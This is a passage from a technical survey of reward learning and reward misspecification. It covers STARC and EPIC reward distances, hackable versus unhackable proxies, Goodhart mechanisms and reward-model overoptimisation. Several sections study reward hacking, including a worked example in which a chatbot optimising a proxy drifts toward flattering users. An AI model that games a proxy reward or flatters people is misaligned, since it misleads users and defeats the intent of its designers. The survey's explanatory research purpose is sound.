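Skalse and Abate illustrate an error about the dynamics with a grid whose edges wrap around. A person earns 1 for each step to the right and −1 for each step to the left, and never slips. The observer wrongly believes that the floor is slippery, so that a step to the right ends up right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. The observer correctly infers that trying to go right earns 1 on average. But under the observer's model, a reward of −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal move to the right has the same average, (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1. If the rewards for moving left are the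 same with the signs reversed, an agent that maximises this reward on the real floor goes left, because each step left earns 1 and each step right earns −1.

Nearly every plausible behavioural model is invariant to S′-redistribution, and models with ordinary exponential discounting are invariant to potential shaping, so more realistic models will mostly have the same weakness. The grid example no longer works if the reward depends only on the state and the action. Even then, the Boltzmann model preserves the ranking of all policies only if the wrong dynamics change behaviour in the same way as a wrong temperature would.

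In the 2023 paper, Skalse and Abate presumed that if the discount factor or the dynamics were slightly wrong, the learned reward would still lead to policies similar to those of the true reward. To check this, they needed a way to measure how far apart two rewards are.

### Measuring the distance between rewards

The obvious measure of the difference between two reward functions is Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared differences between the rewards they assign to individual moves. It can mislead in both directions. Multiplying a reward function by 1,000 produces one that is far from the original but ranks all policies the same way, while a reward function with tiny values is close to its negative, which ranks all policies in the opposite order.

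Adam Gleave and colleagues proposed an alternative, called EPIC, in 2020. It first replaces each reward with a standard representative, a step known as canonicalisation:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[ γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′) ]

The capital letters inside the brackets are states and actions drawn at random from fixed distributions. The formula adds the discounted average reward available from the next state and subtracts the average available from the current one, which cancels any potential-based shaping. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards and defines their distance as √((1 − ρ)/2). Positive scaling doesn't change the correlation, so rewards that differ only by shaping and positive scaling have distance 0.

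EPIC draws S and S′ independently, so it also compares rewards on moves that can never happen. Two rewards that differ only by S′-redistribution can have an EPIC distance close to 1, although they give every policy the same value. In *STARC*, Skalse and colleagues, who included Gleave, canonicalise for S′-redistribution as well. The version used in the sensitivity results has three steps:

1. Among all rewards that differ from the original by shaping and S′-redistribution, take the one with the smallest Euclidean size.
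2. Divide it by that size, unless it is zero.
3. Take half the Euclidean distance between the two results.

The distance is 0 if the rewards rank all policies identically and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. In the two-state example, the true reward's canonical form is 0.25 for staying in A, −0.72 for leaving A, 1.25 for staying in B and −0.78 for leaving B. The table compares the true reward with six others:

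| Other reward | Euclidean distance | STARC distance |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the true reward | 20.1 | 0 |
| The true reward, shaped with potentials 0 in A and 2 in B | 2.7 | 0 |
| Zero everywhere | 2.2 | 0.50 |
| Inferred from the person who is right 90% of the time | 2.3 | 0.54 |
| The proxy that rewards only staying in A | 2.0 | 0.64 |
| The true reward with its sign reversed | 4.5 | 1 |

By Euclidean distance, the proxy is the closest of the six, even though an agent trained on it would never leave A.

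STARC also bounds regret. Suppose training on R₂ moves an agent from policy π₁ to a policy π₂ that is at least as good under R₂. The loss under the true reward R₁ is then limited:

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d(R₁, R₂)

Here d is the STARC distance and U is a constant that depends on the environment. A matching lower bound guarantees that when the distance is large, some pair of policies has a correspondingly large loss. Any other measure with both bounds equals STARC up to constant factors. Gleave and colleagues proved a regret bound for EPIC, but only for optimal policies. Skalse and colleagues found in experiments that STARC can track worst-case regret much more closely than EPIC does.

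The bound covers every pair of policies, including ones that training might never reach. Under the proxy in the table, settling in B and moving back and forth forever both score 0, so the bound must allow a change from the first to the second. That change lowers true value from 18 to 0, which is the whole range, so U must be at least 1/0.64, or about 1.6, in this example. The measure can also place a reward far from the truth even if fully optimising it would do no harm. The reward inferred from the person who is right 90% of the time has the correct optimal policy but is slightly further from the truth than no reward at all.

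An advantage of EPIC is that it doesn't require knowing the transition probabilities. Two rewards at EPIC distance 0 have the same optimal policies under any dynamics with the same discount factor, whereas STARC's guarantees hold only in the environment used to compute it.

### Small errors in behaviour

Skalse and Abate used a distance between rewards to relax the definition of robustness. A model is ε-robust if the inferred reward is always within ε of the true one. The two noisy models tolerate an error exactly when the person behaves as the model predicts for a slightly different reward. Apart from harmless changes, this reward can differ from the true one by up to about 2ε times the true reward's canonical size. In the two-state example, ε = 0.1 allows a change of 0.33. The 2024 paper gives about half this amount because its proof omits the factor of one half in the distance. The long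 article corrects the error.

In the worst case, even a small error in the discount factor or the dynamics can do substantial harm. If actions affect where the agent goes, no model that is unaffected by reward shaping is ε-robust to a wrong discount factor for any ε below 0.5, however small the error. Likewise, no model that is unaffected by S′-redistribution is ε-robust to wrong dynamics for any such ε. As in the transfer results, two rewards that produce the same behaviour can be almost 1 apart, so no single inference can be much closer than 0.5 to both. An observer who ignored the data and inferred zero reward would also be at a distance of 0.5, so a guarantee at that level is useless.

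Skalse and Abate also consider models that always predict nearly the right policy. An observer can recover the reward safely from such a model only if very different rewards always produce noticeably different policies. No continuous model has this property, and both noisy models are continuous. If the rewards in the two-state example were a hundred times smaller, a Boltzmann-rational agent with α = 1 would stay in B 51.0% of the time, and an agent with the reversed reward would stay 49.5% of the time. Their probabilities of leaving A would be almost identical. A modelling error of 1.5 percentage points could therefore reverse the inferred reward.

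Skalse concedes that this proof relies on agents who barely care about anything. Requiring rewards to have a minimum canonical size would exclude these cases. A minimum Euclidean size would not, because one can add a large shaping term to both tiny rewards without changing behaviour. If the canonical size also has an upper limit, small enough errors in behaviour cause only small errors in the reward under the noisy models, because these models are continuous and never give the same policy for two different canonical rewards. The perturbation theorem therefore matters mainly for agents who are nearly indifferent. The discount and dynamics results are harder to avoid, because for every true reward there is a distant reward that the data cannot rule out.

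### Evidence that better models give better rewards

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reached a more optimistic conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. In their setting, the observer infers the reward's parameters θ by choosing the values that make the demonstrations most probable. They measure reward error as the squared distance between the inferred and true parameters, and model error as the KL divergence between the person's real and assumed action probabilities.

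Hong and colleagues first show that if actions are continuous, an arbitrarily small error in the model of the human can cause a reward error of more than half the largest possible squared distance. In their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and θ determines whether low or high numbers give the most reward. The person behaves almost exactly as the observer assumes, except when θ is below 0.001. In that case, the person is a billion times more likely to pick a number in a tiny interval around the one the observer sees. Seeing that number is therefore overwhelming evidence for a low θ, but the observer doesn't recognize it. They consider this unlikely in practice because the bias has to occur exactly where the data are.

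Their positive result requires strong log-concavity. The logarithm of each action's probability must curve downwards as a function of θ, at a rate of at least c. Roughly, an action that becomes less attractive as a parameter rises cannot become more attractive again later. Under this assumption, averaging over datasets,

E[ ‖θ_inferred − θ_true‖² ] ≤ (2/c) · (average KL divergence in the states that the person visits)

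With c = 0.5 and a divergence of 0.01, the expected squared error is at most 0.04, or an error of about 0.2 in the parameters. Halving the divergence halves this bound. Hong and colleagues also give a simple navigation task that violates the assumption.

They then bound the divergence for particular biases. For a wrong discount factor, the bound is proportional to the error in the discount factor, but it can be very loose. With two actions, rewards of at most 2, and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89, the bound is 7.3. For an entropy-maximising agent in the two-state example, the actual divergence is below 0.0001.

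The experiments tested whether reward error stays small when model error is small:

| Task | What the observer had to infer | How the demonstrator differed from the assumed model |
|---|---|---|
| Three grid worlds, where 30% of moves went astray | Reward for reaching the goal, compared with 1 for a nearer stopping point | Underestimated the risk of going astray, or was short-sighted |
| Three versions of the game Lunar Lander | Horizontal position of the landing pad | Misjudged the engines' power, or was still learning |
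| Lunar Lander with simplified controls | The same | Imitated 10 human players |

In the simulations, reward error grew at most in proportion to the divergence. For the human test, Hong and colleagues trained a policy to imitate the pooled play of the 10 people, who often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The observer's model was a mixture of this policy and a near-optimal one. As the share of the human policy rose, both the divergence and the reward error fell. The absence of sudden jumps in the error is more informative than its decline, because the error had to disappear once the model matched the demonstrator. Each experiment involved inferring only a single number, which leaves little room for the ambiguity behind Skalse and Abate's results.

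### Do the two conclusions conflict?

Both sets of theorems can be true because they make different assumptions about which rewards are possible. Suppose a Boltzmann-rational person in the two-state example has α = 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, but the observer assumes 0.89. If the observer knows that switching earns nothing, only a and b are unknown. The gaps of 0.8 and 3.8 then give 0.89b − a = 0.8 and 1.89b = 3.8, so a = 0.99 and b = 2.01. An error of 0.01 in the discount factor therefore changes the inferred rewards by about 1%. If the observer allows any reward for any move, shaping becomes possible and the error in the inferred rewards has no limit.

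Strong log-concavity rules out this ambiguity. Shaping changes the reward without changing any action probability, so the log-probabilities are flat in that direction, whereas strong log-concavity requires them to curve downwards. Hong and colleagues also assume that a single set of parameters fits the data best, and say they treat identifiability as a separate issue. Skalse and Abate object that this uniqueness fails in most real cases, and that Hong and colleagues leave log-concavity mostly unexamined. They also criticise the use of Euclidean distance, which would count a tiny reward and its reverse as nearly the same.

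The optimistic result therefore applies when designers can confidently describe the reward with a few well-chosen parameters, such as the position of a landing pad. It doesn't apply directly to a reward represented by a neural network, because many different parameter settings can produce the same function. For such rewards, Skalse and Abate's theorems show that there is no guarantee without further restrictions, but they don't establish how often inference fails.

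Larger errors in the model can do serious harm even without an adversary. In simulations on random MDPs and a car-driving task, *Human irrationality* compared an observer who knew the person's type of irrationality with one who always assumed Boltzmann rationality. Wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality impaired inference far more than the differences between types of irrationality did. In one grid world, a person who looks at most four steps ahead goes to a nearby reward because a larger one is more than four steps away. The observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality concludes that the distant reward can't be worth much more than the nearby one.

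### Use of the results

EPIC came out before STARC, and in 2024 Skalse and Abate described it as the most widely used distance of this kind, judging by citations. The same research group makes the clearest technical use of STARC, stating the quantitative theorems in its 2024 paper and long article in terms of that distance. Lazzati and Metelli instead measure the loss in the intended use.

Skalse and Abate advise using IRL cautiously, inspecting the rewards it produces, combining it with other data, and training agents with methods that allow for errors in the reward. They do not propose a specific change to RLHF, and their theorems about the three standard models concern demonstrations, not comparisons.

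Misjudging the noise level is the error that the noisy models tolerate best, but even it can matter in RLHF. If human judges are half as noisy as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, the reward model's scores come out twice as large. The ranking of answers stays the same, but doubling the scores has the same effect as halving β, the weight on the KL penalty. An answer's odds that should rise by a factor of 2.7 would rise by a factor of 7.4, so the trained policy moves further from the reference policy than its designers intended.

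## When is it safe to optimise an imperfect reward?

A proxy would be completely safe to optimise if no change of policy could raise its value while lowering the true value. Skalse and colleagues call such a pair of rewards unhackable in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (NeurIPS 2022). Their definition allows either value to stay the same while the other rises.

Some proxies pass this test for uninteresting reasons. An equivalent proxy ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward, and a trivial one gives every policy the same value, so training on it favours none of them. Skalse and colleagues asked whether any other proxies pass, such as a narrower reward that leaves out some of what people want.

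### A robot that cleans three rooms

In their main example, a household robot decides which of three rooms to clean, and its reward is the sum of the values of the rooms it cleans. The values are in the order attic, bedroom, kitchen:

| True reward | Proxy | Hackable? | Plans that the two rewards rank in opposite orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 0) | No | None |
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 0, 0) | Yes | Attic alone (true 1, proxy 1); bedroom and kitchen (true 2, proxy 0) |
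| (1, 1.5, 2) | (1, 1, 1) | No | None |
| (1, 1.5, 3) | (1, 1, 1) | Yes | Attic and bedroom (true 2.5, proxy 2); kitchen alone (true 3, proxy 1) |

The proxy (1, 1, 0) gives no weight to the kitchen. If one plan scores higher than another under this proxy, it must include at least one more of the other two rooms, the attic and the bedroom. The lower-scoring plan can make up at most one point by including the kitchen, so its true reward is never higher.

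Omitting rooms from the proxy is harmless only if they are together worth no more than the smallest gap between two different proxy scores. Skalse and colleagues suggest a weaker condition, that the omitted rooms be worth less in total than any single included room. This is enough when the included rooms are worth the same, but not in general. Suppose the attic is worth 1, the bedroom 1.5 and the kitchen 0.7, and the proxy omits the kitchen. The kitchen is worth less than either of the other rooms, but the proxy prefers the bedroom alone (1.5) to the attic and kitchen (1), which are really worth 1.7. The smallest gap here is 0.5, so the kitchen is worth too much to omit.

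A designer can't rely on a series of safe steps either. Replacing (1, 1, 1) with (1, 1, 0) is safe, and so is replacing (1, 1, 0) with (1, 0, 0), but (1, 0, 0) is hackable with respect to (1, 1, 1).

A simplification is a stricter kind of unhackable proxy. It gives equal value to some policies that the true reward ranks differently, and it keeps every tie in the true reward. With true values of 1, 1.5 and 2, the robot's eight possible plans all have different values, so there are no ties to keep, and the proxy (1, 1, 1) is a simplification. The proxy (1, 1, 0) is not a simplification of (1, 1, 1), because (1, 1, 1) gives the attic and the kitchen equal value while (1, 1, 0) gives the attic more.

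The definition of a hackable pair treats the two rewards symmetrically, which Skalse and colleagues consider its main problem. A pair counts as hackable even if the only reversals involve elaborate behaviour with a low proxy value and a high true value. Training on the proxy is unlikely to find such behaviour. In their example, an agent learning to wash dishes won't solve climate change along the way. They worry more when the behaviour is simple, because an agent might learn it early in training, so that its designers come to trust the proxy, and then lose it as the proxy value rises further.

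### What changes when the agent can act at random

Coarse measurements are often safe. Rounding people's heights to the nearest centimetre never reverses the order of two people, but it can reverse the order of two averages. Two people who are both 180.4 cm tall have a higher average height than two people of 180.0 and 180.6 cm. After rounding, the averages are 180 and 180.5, so the second pair appears taller. The value of a policy that acts at random is also an average. Suppose an agent chooses once among three actions:

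| Policy | True value | Proxy value |
|---|---|---|
| First action | 0 | 0 |
| Second action | 1 | 0 |
| Third action | 2 | 1 |
| First action 60% of the time, third action 40% | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The proxy puts no two actions in the wrong order, but it ranks the mixture above the second action, while the true reward ranks it below. The cleaning robot's safe proxy fails in the same way. If the robot can toss a coin to decide whether to clean the attic, the proxy (1, 1, 0) assigns 0.5 to this policy and 0 to cleaning the kitchen, although the true values are 0.5 and 1.

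Theorem 1 of Skalse and colleagues states that if a set of policies contains an open set, any two non-trivial rewards that are unhackable on it are equivalent on it. A set contains an open set if it includes some policy and every policy reached by a small enough change to its action probabilities, as the set of all policies does. The paper's abstract says that one of the two rewards must be constant, but this omits equivalent pairs such as a reward and its double. A non-trivial proxy that is unhackable on all policies must therefore match the true reward exactly, apart from harmless changes such as shaping and scaling.

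The proof is short if policies can have memory, because an agent can then toss a coin at the start of an episode and follow one of two policies until the end. Suppose a non-trivial true reward and a non-trivial proxy are unhackable. Some policy must then be best under both rewards, and another must be worst under both. Consider mixtures that follow the best policy with probability λ and the worst policy otherwise. Any policy π has the same true value as the mixture with λ = α, for some α, and the same proxy value as the mixture with λ = β, for some β. If α and β differed, a mixture with λ between them would be better than π under one reward and worse under the other, so the pair would be hackable. Therefore α equals β for every policy, and the two rewards rank all policies identically.

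In the three-action example, the third action is the best and the first is the worst under both rewards. The second action has α = 0.5 and β = 0, so every mixture that takes the third action more than 0% but less than 50% of the time produces a reversal.

This argument doesn't cover policies without memory. In a hallway, an agent with memory can pick a direction at random and keep going, but an agent without memory that mixes left and right has to choose again at every step. For memoryless policies, Skalse and colleagues use the occupancy measure. Within an open set of policies that use every action, different policies have different occupancies, because dividing each action's occupancy by the total for its state gives back the policy. The space of policies and the space of occupancies also have the same dimension, |S|(|A| − 1), where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. Invariance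 of domain, a theorem from topology, then guarantees that the occupancies of these policies form an open set in their space, with room to move in every direction around each point.

Value is linear in occupancy, so each reward has a single direction of steepest increase throughout this region. If the two rewards' directions differ, some small step raises one value and lowers the other. If the directions are the same, one value is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. By linearity, this relationship also holds for every policy in the larger set.

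### Good policies and small losses

Reversals can occur between good policies as well as bad ones, so they can matter even though training usually leaves bad policies behind. Corollary 2 shows that the theorem still applies if one considers only policies within some fixed distance of the optimal value, or only policies that take one action in each state with high probability, because both sets contain open sets. In the three-action example, one policy takes the third action 94% of the time and the first action otherwise. Another takes the third action 90% of the time and the second action otherwise. The first policy scores higher on the proxy, 0.94 to 0.90, but the second scores higher on the true reward, 1.90 to 1.88.

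In a later post about *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, Skalse adds that the theorem also applies to policies close to a given base policy. Using a KL penalty to keep a language model near its reference policy is therefore not enough to make a proxy unhackable.

These reversals count under the definition however small they are. In the three-action example, if every policy is allowed, a change that raises the proxy can lower the true value by almost 1. If the agent has to take the third action at least 90% of the time, the loss is always below 0.1. Skalse and colleagues suggest counting a reversal only if the difference in true value exceeds some threshold ε.

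If the proxy and the true reward differ by at most δ on every step, a policy's proxy value and true value differ by at most δ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. Switching to a policy with a higher proxy value can therefore lower the true value by at most twice that amount. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the loss is at most 0.2. The STARC distance gives a similar bound that also allows for harmless differences between the rewards, such as shaping.

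The bound grows with the length of the task, so a proxy that looks nearly right can still cause a large loss. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an environment where an agent earns a large reward for reaching a goal but then has to spend a very long time elsewhere. The proxy differs from the true reward only in giving one twentieth of that amount at an intermediate state, which is useful only as a means to the goal. Suppose the goal gives a reward of 100 and the agent can reach it about once in 1,000 steps, for an average of 0.1 per step. Staying at the intermediate state earns 5 per step under the proxy, so an agent trained on the proxy stays there and never reaches the goal.

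A hackable pair doesn't guarantee hacking either. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which training on hand-made proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. The pairs in all nine settings could be hackable, since the theorem requires only that the proxy be non-trivial and rank some policies differently than the true reward does. According to *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), Laidlaw and colleagues later proposed a less strict definition, based on whether the proxy's optimal policy does worse than a reference policy.

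### Finite sets of policies

The theorem relies on small adjustments to policies, which a finite set does not allow. Theorem 2 states that on any finite set of policies, every reward has a non-trivial proxy that is unhackable but not equivalent. To prove it, Skalse and colleagues gradually turn the true reward into its negative, along a path that avoids trivial rewards. This eventually reverses every preference between policies, and each preference must pass through a tie before it reverses. They stop at the first tie, where the reward ranks no two policies in the wrong order but gives equal value to at least two that the true reward distinguishes.

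The theorem needs a small correction because it fails when the set contains only two policies. Every non-trivial reward then prefers one of them, so it either agrees with the true reward or reverses it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), by researchers at Edinburgh and Stanford, points out that the theorem fails more generally whenever all the policies' occupancies lie on a single line, because the true reward then can't turn into its negative without becoming trivial on the way. The theorem holds in all other cases.

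Skalse and colleagues illustrate finite policy sets with a two-state environment that has four deterministic policies. They found by computer that a reward function can produce only 12 of the 24 possible strict rankings of these policies. The occupancies of the four policies lie in a plane, and a reward acts as a direction in that plane. As the direction turns through a full circle, each of the six pairs of policies ties twice, which gives 12 ties with 12 rankings between them. From any ranking, a designer can therefore tie either of only two pairs without first reversing another preference, and cannot tie both at once.

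Skalse now doubts that the finite case is much use in practice, because the new reward often differs only slightly from the old one. A neural network whose weights have limited precision can represent only finitely many policies, so the theorem technically applies to it. But these policies are so close together that even a tiny change in the reward would reverse the ranking of some of them.

Whether a finite set allows a non-trivial simplification depends on how many ties the proxy has to preserve. Let d be the number of independent directions in which the policies' occupancies differ. Let k be the number of independent directions among differences between policies that the true reward ranks equally. Theorem 3, with d defined in this way, states that a non-trivial simplification exists exactly when

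k ≤ d − 2

Each of the k directions imposes one equation on the proxy, which leaves d − k dimensions to choose from. Scaling the true reward uses one of these, so the designer needs at least one more to change the ranking. The paper counts independent occupancy vectors instead of differences between them, which makes d too large by one. By that count, even a set of two policies would allow a non-trivial simplification.

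For the cleaning robot, d is 3 if a plan's value must be a sum over rooms. With true values of (1, 1, 1), the three rooms tie, so k is 2. Any proxy that preserves these ties must give all three rooms the same value, so no non-trivial simplification exists. With true values of (1, 1.5, 2), there are no ties, so k is 0 and the designer can use (1, 1, 1) as the proxy.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also applies the definition to errors in a world model, which is an agent's learned model of how its environment responds to actions. Planning with a wrong model can lead an agent to prefer the worse of two policies, even if its reward is correct. The original proof doesn't work here because value isn't linear in the transition probabilities. The paper instead compares how the two values change with small changes in the policy, and proves a general theorem that covers errors in both rewards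 and world models. On any set of policies that contains an open set, two non-trivial world models either rank all policies identically or rank some pair in strictly opposite orders. The guarantee for finite sets doesn't hold for world models.

The paper calls the original definition restrictive and proves a graded result for world models. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, the discount factor is 0.9, and the two models' probabilities for any event after one action differ by at most 0.001. Then if policy A's value exceeds policy B's by more than 0.1 under one model, B's cannot exceed A's by more than 0.1 under the other, on a scale where values can reach 10. The paper makes technical use of the 2022 results by correcting one theorem, deriving another in a new way and extending the definition.

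### When the proxy omits something people value

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when optimising an incomplete proxy is certain to do harm, whatever path the optimiser takes. In their model, the state of the world consists of several attributes, and a person always prefers more of each. Each attribute has a minimum, and a resource constraint limits how much of them all is possible. The person gives a robot a proxy that increases with some attributes but ignores at least one. The robot then changes the world continuously and eventually maximises the proxy.

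Their example is a system that recommends content. The designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but they include only revenue and engagement in the proxy. True utility is the sum of all four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Suppose the system starts with little revenue and engagement and a lot of diversity and well-being:

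| Stage | Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| All four equal | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimising the proxy helps at first, because revenue and engagement are scarce, but eventually leaves the designers worse off than when they started. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if optimisation converges to some state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its minimum there. Otherwise the robot could reduce one of them further and use the freed resources to raise the proxy.

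In this example the minimum is zero, which limits the damage. The main theorem gives a condition under which only the minimums limit the damage. The condition is that for every utility level u, the feasible states with utility at least u form a compact set. Roughly, this means that moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is impossible or worse than u. If the condition holds, then for any incomplete proxy and any u, however low, utility ends up at or below u, provided that an ignored attribute can fall far enough. If it doesn't hold, there is some incomplete proxy that a robot can optimise fully while utility keeps returning to a fixed level.

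The proof of the first part starts with the set of feasible states that have utility of at least u. By compactness, one of these states has the highest proxy value in the set. From that state, the robot can still take resources from an attribute the proxy omits and use them to raise one it includes. The new state has a higher proxy value than any state in the set, so a robot that fully optimises the proxy must leave the set.

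Diminishing returns can create this situation. Suppose the total of two attributes, x and y, can't exceed 0, and the proxy counts only x. If utility is x + y, the robot can exchange y for x forever without lowering utility. If utility is −exp(−x) − exp(−y), each further unit of x adds less utility, and each further unit of y lost lowers utility by more. Moving from x = y = 0 to x = 3 and y = −3 lowers utility from −2 to about −20.

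Skalse and colleagues observe that this result depends on special conditions, such as diminishing returns, whereas hackable pairs exist in every MDP. But under those conditions Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell reach a stronger conclusion, that harm is inevitable rather than just possible. Their assumption about resources is reasonable, since many real choices involve scarce time or money. Their assumption that the robot optimises without limit is less realistic, because designers can stop it.

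One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose is to make the robot keep every ignored attribute at its current level. Improving a suitable proxy then also improves true utility, but the robot has to avoid affecting many things that nobody has listed for it.

The other remedy is to update the proxy regularly, so that it always contains the attributes that matter most at the time. Sensitivity, the utility gained per unit of resource spent on an attribute, measures how much that attribute matters. In the recommendation example, the sensitivity of an attribute at level s is 1/(2s). At the start it is 0.5 for revenue and engagement and 0.07 for diversity and well-being, so the designers' proxy is the right one. When all four attributes reach 5, their sensitivities are equal and utility is at its maximum of 20, so the designers should stop the system or change the proxy.

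This works only if the robot sacrifices no more than it must to raise its proxy. A robot that destroyed a great deal of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue would still raise its proxy, and the best guarantee against such a robot comes from switching it off immediately. The robot must also change the world slowly compared with the updates and let people make them. If designers combine the two remedies and choose the most and least sensitive attributes at each update, the process converges to the best possible state, given suitable assumptions about the shapes of the utility and the constraint.

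The designers never have to write down their whole utility function, but they must judge which attributes matter most in the current state. This judgement is easier for revenue than for community well-being, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe as extremely hard to measure.

### Are learned rewards only aids to training?

Skalse and colleagues conclude from their theorem that a reward learned from human data is almost certainly hackable and "cannot be safely optimized", because it will almost never rank all policies exactly as the true reward does. They recommend treating learned rewards as aids to policy learning rather than as specifications of what people want. They apply the same reasoning to rewards for narrow tasks, which will conflict somewhere with a reward that captures people's broader values. The alternatives they list include imitating people and adding explicit constraints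 to the task.

The conclusion is stronger than the theorem supports. In the three-action example, the pair is hackable, yet an agent that fully optimises the proxy takes the third action, which is also best under the true reward. The theorem rules out a guarantee that every improvement in the proxy is harmless, but designers might still be able to limit the loss or show that training avoids the harmful changes. It applies equally to a proxy that is almost perfect and one that is badly wrong, so it can't help a designer choose between them. Skalse and colleagues themselves caution against drawing strong lessons from it.

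Their practical advice is sounder. They suggest using a learned reward to train a policy in a controlled setting, then checking the policy itself before deployment. This is sensible for any reward that might be wrong, including a hand-written one, because a high proxy score is weak evidence of good behaviour once training has optimised that score. But the check also becomes a proxy if developers test many policies and keep the one with the best result.

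## Why does more optimisation first help and then hurt?

The theorems about hackable pairs do not predict when training will do harm. In practice, training on a proxy often improves true performance for a while and then damages it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this rise and fall in language models. Researchers connect it with Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy that statistical patterns tend to break down once policymakers try to use them for control.

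### Four ways for a proxy to fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms. In the table, G is the true value and M is the proxy value.

| Mechanism | Formal reading | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | M = G + noise, so choosing a high M also chooses high noise | Hiring on a test score that partly reflects luck |
| Extremal | G = M + x up to some level of M, and G = M + y above it | A wind gauge reads too low in winds beyond its design limit |
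| Causal | Someone sets M directly, which breaks its link with G | A teacher raises grades without teaching more |
| Adversarial | M = G + X, and an agent with another goal raises X | People breed cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones |

The regressional case is the simplest. Suppose the true value and the noise both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and someone keeps only the options with the highest proxy values:

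| Options kept | Average proxy value | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 2.48 | 1.24 |
| Top 1% | 3.77 | 1.88 |
| Top 0.1% | 4.76 | 2.38 |

On average, half of a high score is noise. But the true value still rises as selection gets stricter, so the result is disappointing rather than harmful. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the easiest form of Goodhart's law to overcome, because someone who knows the size of the noise can correct for it, here by halving every score. A forum post, *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, doubts that the original law was about this case.

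The extremal mechanism can make the true value rise and then fall. Suppose the true value is M − M²/20, but the designer has seen only options with M below 1, where the second term hardly matters. The true value rises to 5 at M = 10, then falls back to 0 at M = 20.

Researchers still use these categories. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) cites them to distinguish harmless drift in a proxy from optimisation that exploits the proxy's errors. The categories do not show when the true value will start to fall in a given task.

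### A path that bends

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* offers an explanation, for MDPs, of why more optimisation first helps and then hurts. Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, including Skalse, posted the paper in 2023 and published it at ICLR in 2024.

Their explanation uses the occupancy measure. Occupancies cannot be negative and must satisfy one linear equation per state, which sets the visits to that state equal to the starts there plus the discounted arrivals. The occupancies of all policies therefore form a polytope, a convex shape with flat faces, whose corners correspond to deterministic policies. Each reward has a single uphill direction in this polytope, and the angle between the directions for the proxy and the true reward measures how far apart the two rewards are. This angle is a form of the STARC distance, so shaping and scale do not affect it.

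An example shows how the true value can start to fall. Suppose a chatbot receives factual questions and requests for feedback equally often. Let x be the probability that it checks its facts before answering a question, and y the probability that it flatters a user who wants feedback. The possible policies fill a square with corners at (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Fact-checking is useful and flattery is harmful, so the true value is x − 0.5y. The proxy rewards both, so its value is x + 0.5y. The true value increases fastest in the direction (1, −0.5) and the proxy in the direction (1, 0.5), which are 53° apart.

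Training starts in the middle of the square, where the chatbot acts at random, and follows the steepest path up the proxy:

| Point on the path | x | y | Proxy value | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Path reaches the edge | 1 | 0.75 | 1.375 | 0.625 |
| End | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

At first the path follows the proxy's direction, and the true value rises because the angle between the two rewards is below 90°. At x = 1 the chatbot already checks every fact, so it can raise the proxy only by flattering more. The path then turns along the edge, and the true value falls. The resource limit in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's recommendation example has a similar effect.

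In larger tasks the polytope has many faces, and the path can bend at each one. Karwowski and colleagues prove that the proxy gained per unit of distance never increases from one leg to the next. If the second of two consecutive legs were steeper, a straight line from the start of the first to the end of the second would be steeper than the first leg. The polytope is convex, so that line lies inside it, and steepest ascent would have taken it. Each leg therefore points at least as far from the proxy's direction as the leg before it. A leg at an angle φ to the proxy can lower a true reward at an angle θ to the proxy only if φ + θ exceeds 90°, so a later leg may lower the true reward even when earlier legs could not.

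Ordinary training follows this path only roughly. If the chatbot maximises the proxy plus an entropy bonus, and its designers gradually shrink the bonus, its path curves instead of turning sharply at the corner. The chatbot's true value peaks at about 0.54 before falling to 0.5.

Whether optimisation helps at first also depends on the starting policy. In the two-state example from earlier sections, the true reward and the proxy that rewards only staying in A are 80° apart. Steepest ascent on this proxy from a completely random policy raises the true value from 7.25 to 10 and never lowers it. But if training starts from the coin-tossing policy, the true value only falls. That policy never leaves B, so it lies on the boundary of the polytope, where the true value need not rise at first.

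### How often did true reward fall?

Karwowski and colleagues tested the prediction in small simulated environments: grids of up to 14 by 14 squares, grids with a cliff that the agent can slip off, branching trees, and MDPs with random transitions and up to 512 states. In each, they drew two random reward functions and set a random share of the entries to zero. They used one as the true reward and made ten proxies by moving in steps from the first reward towards the second. Two random vectors with many entries are nearly perpendicular, so the proxies covered a wide range of angles.

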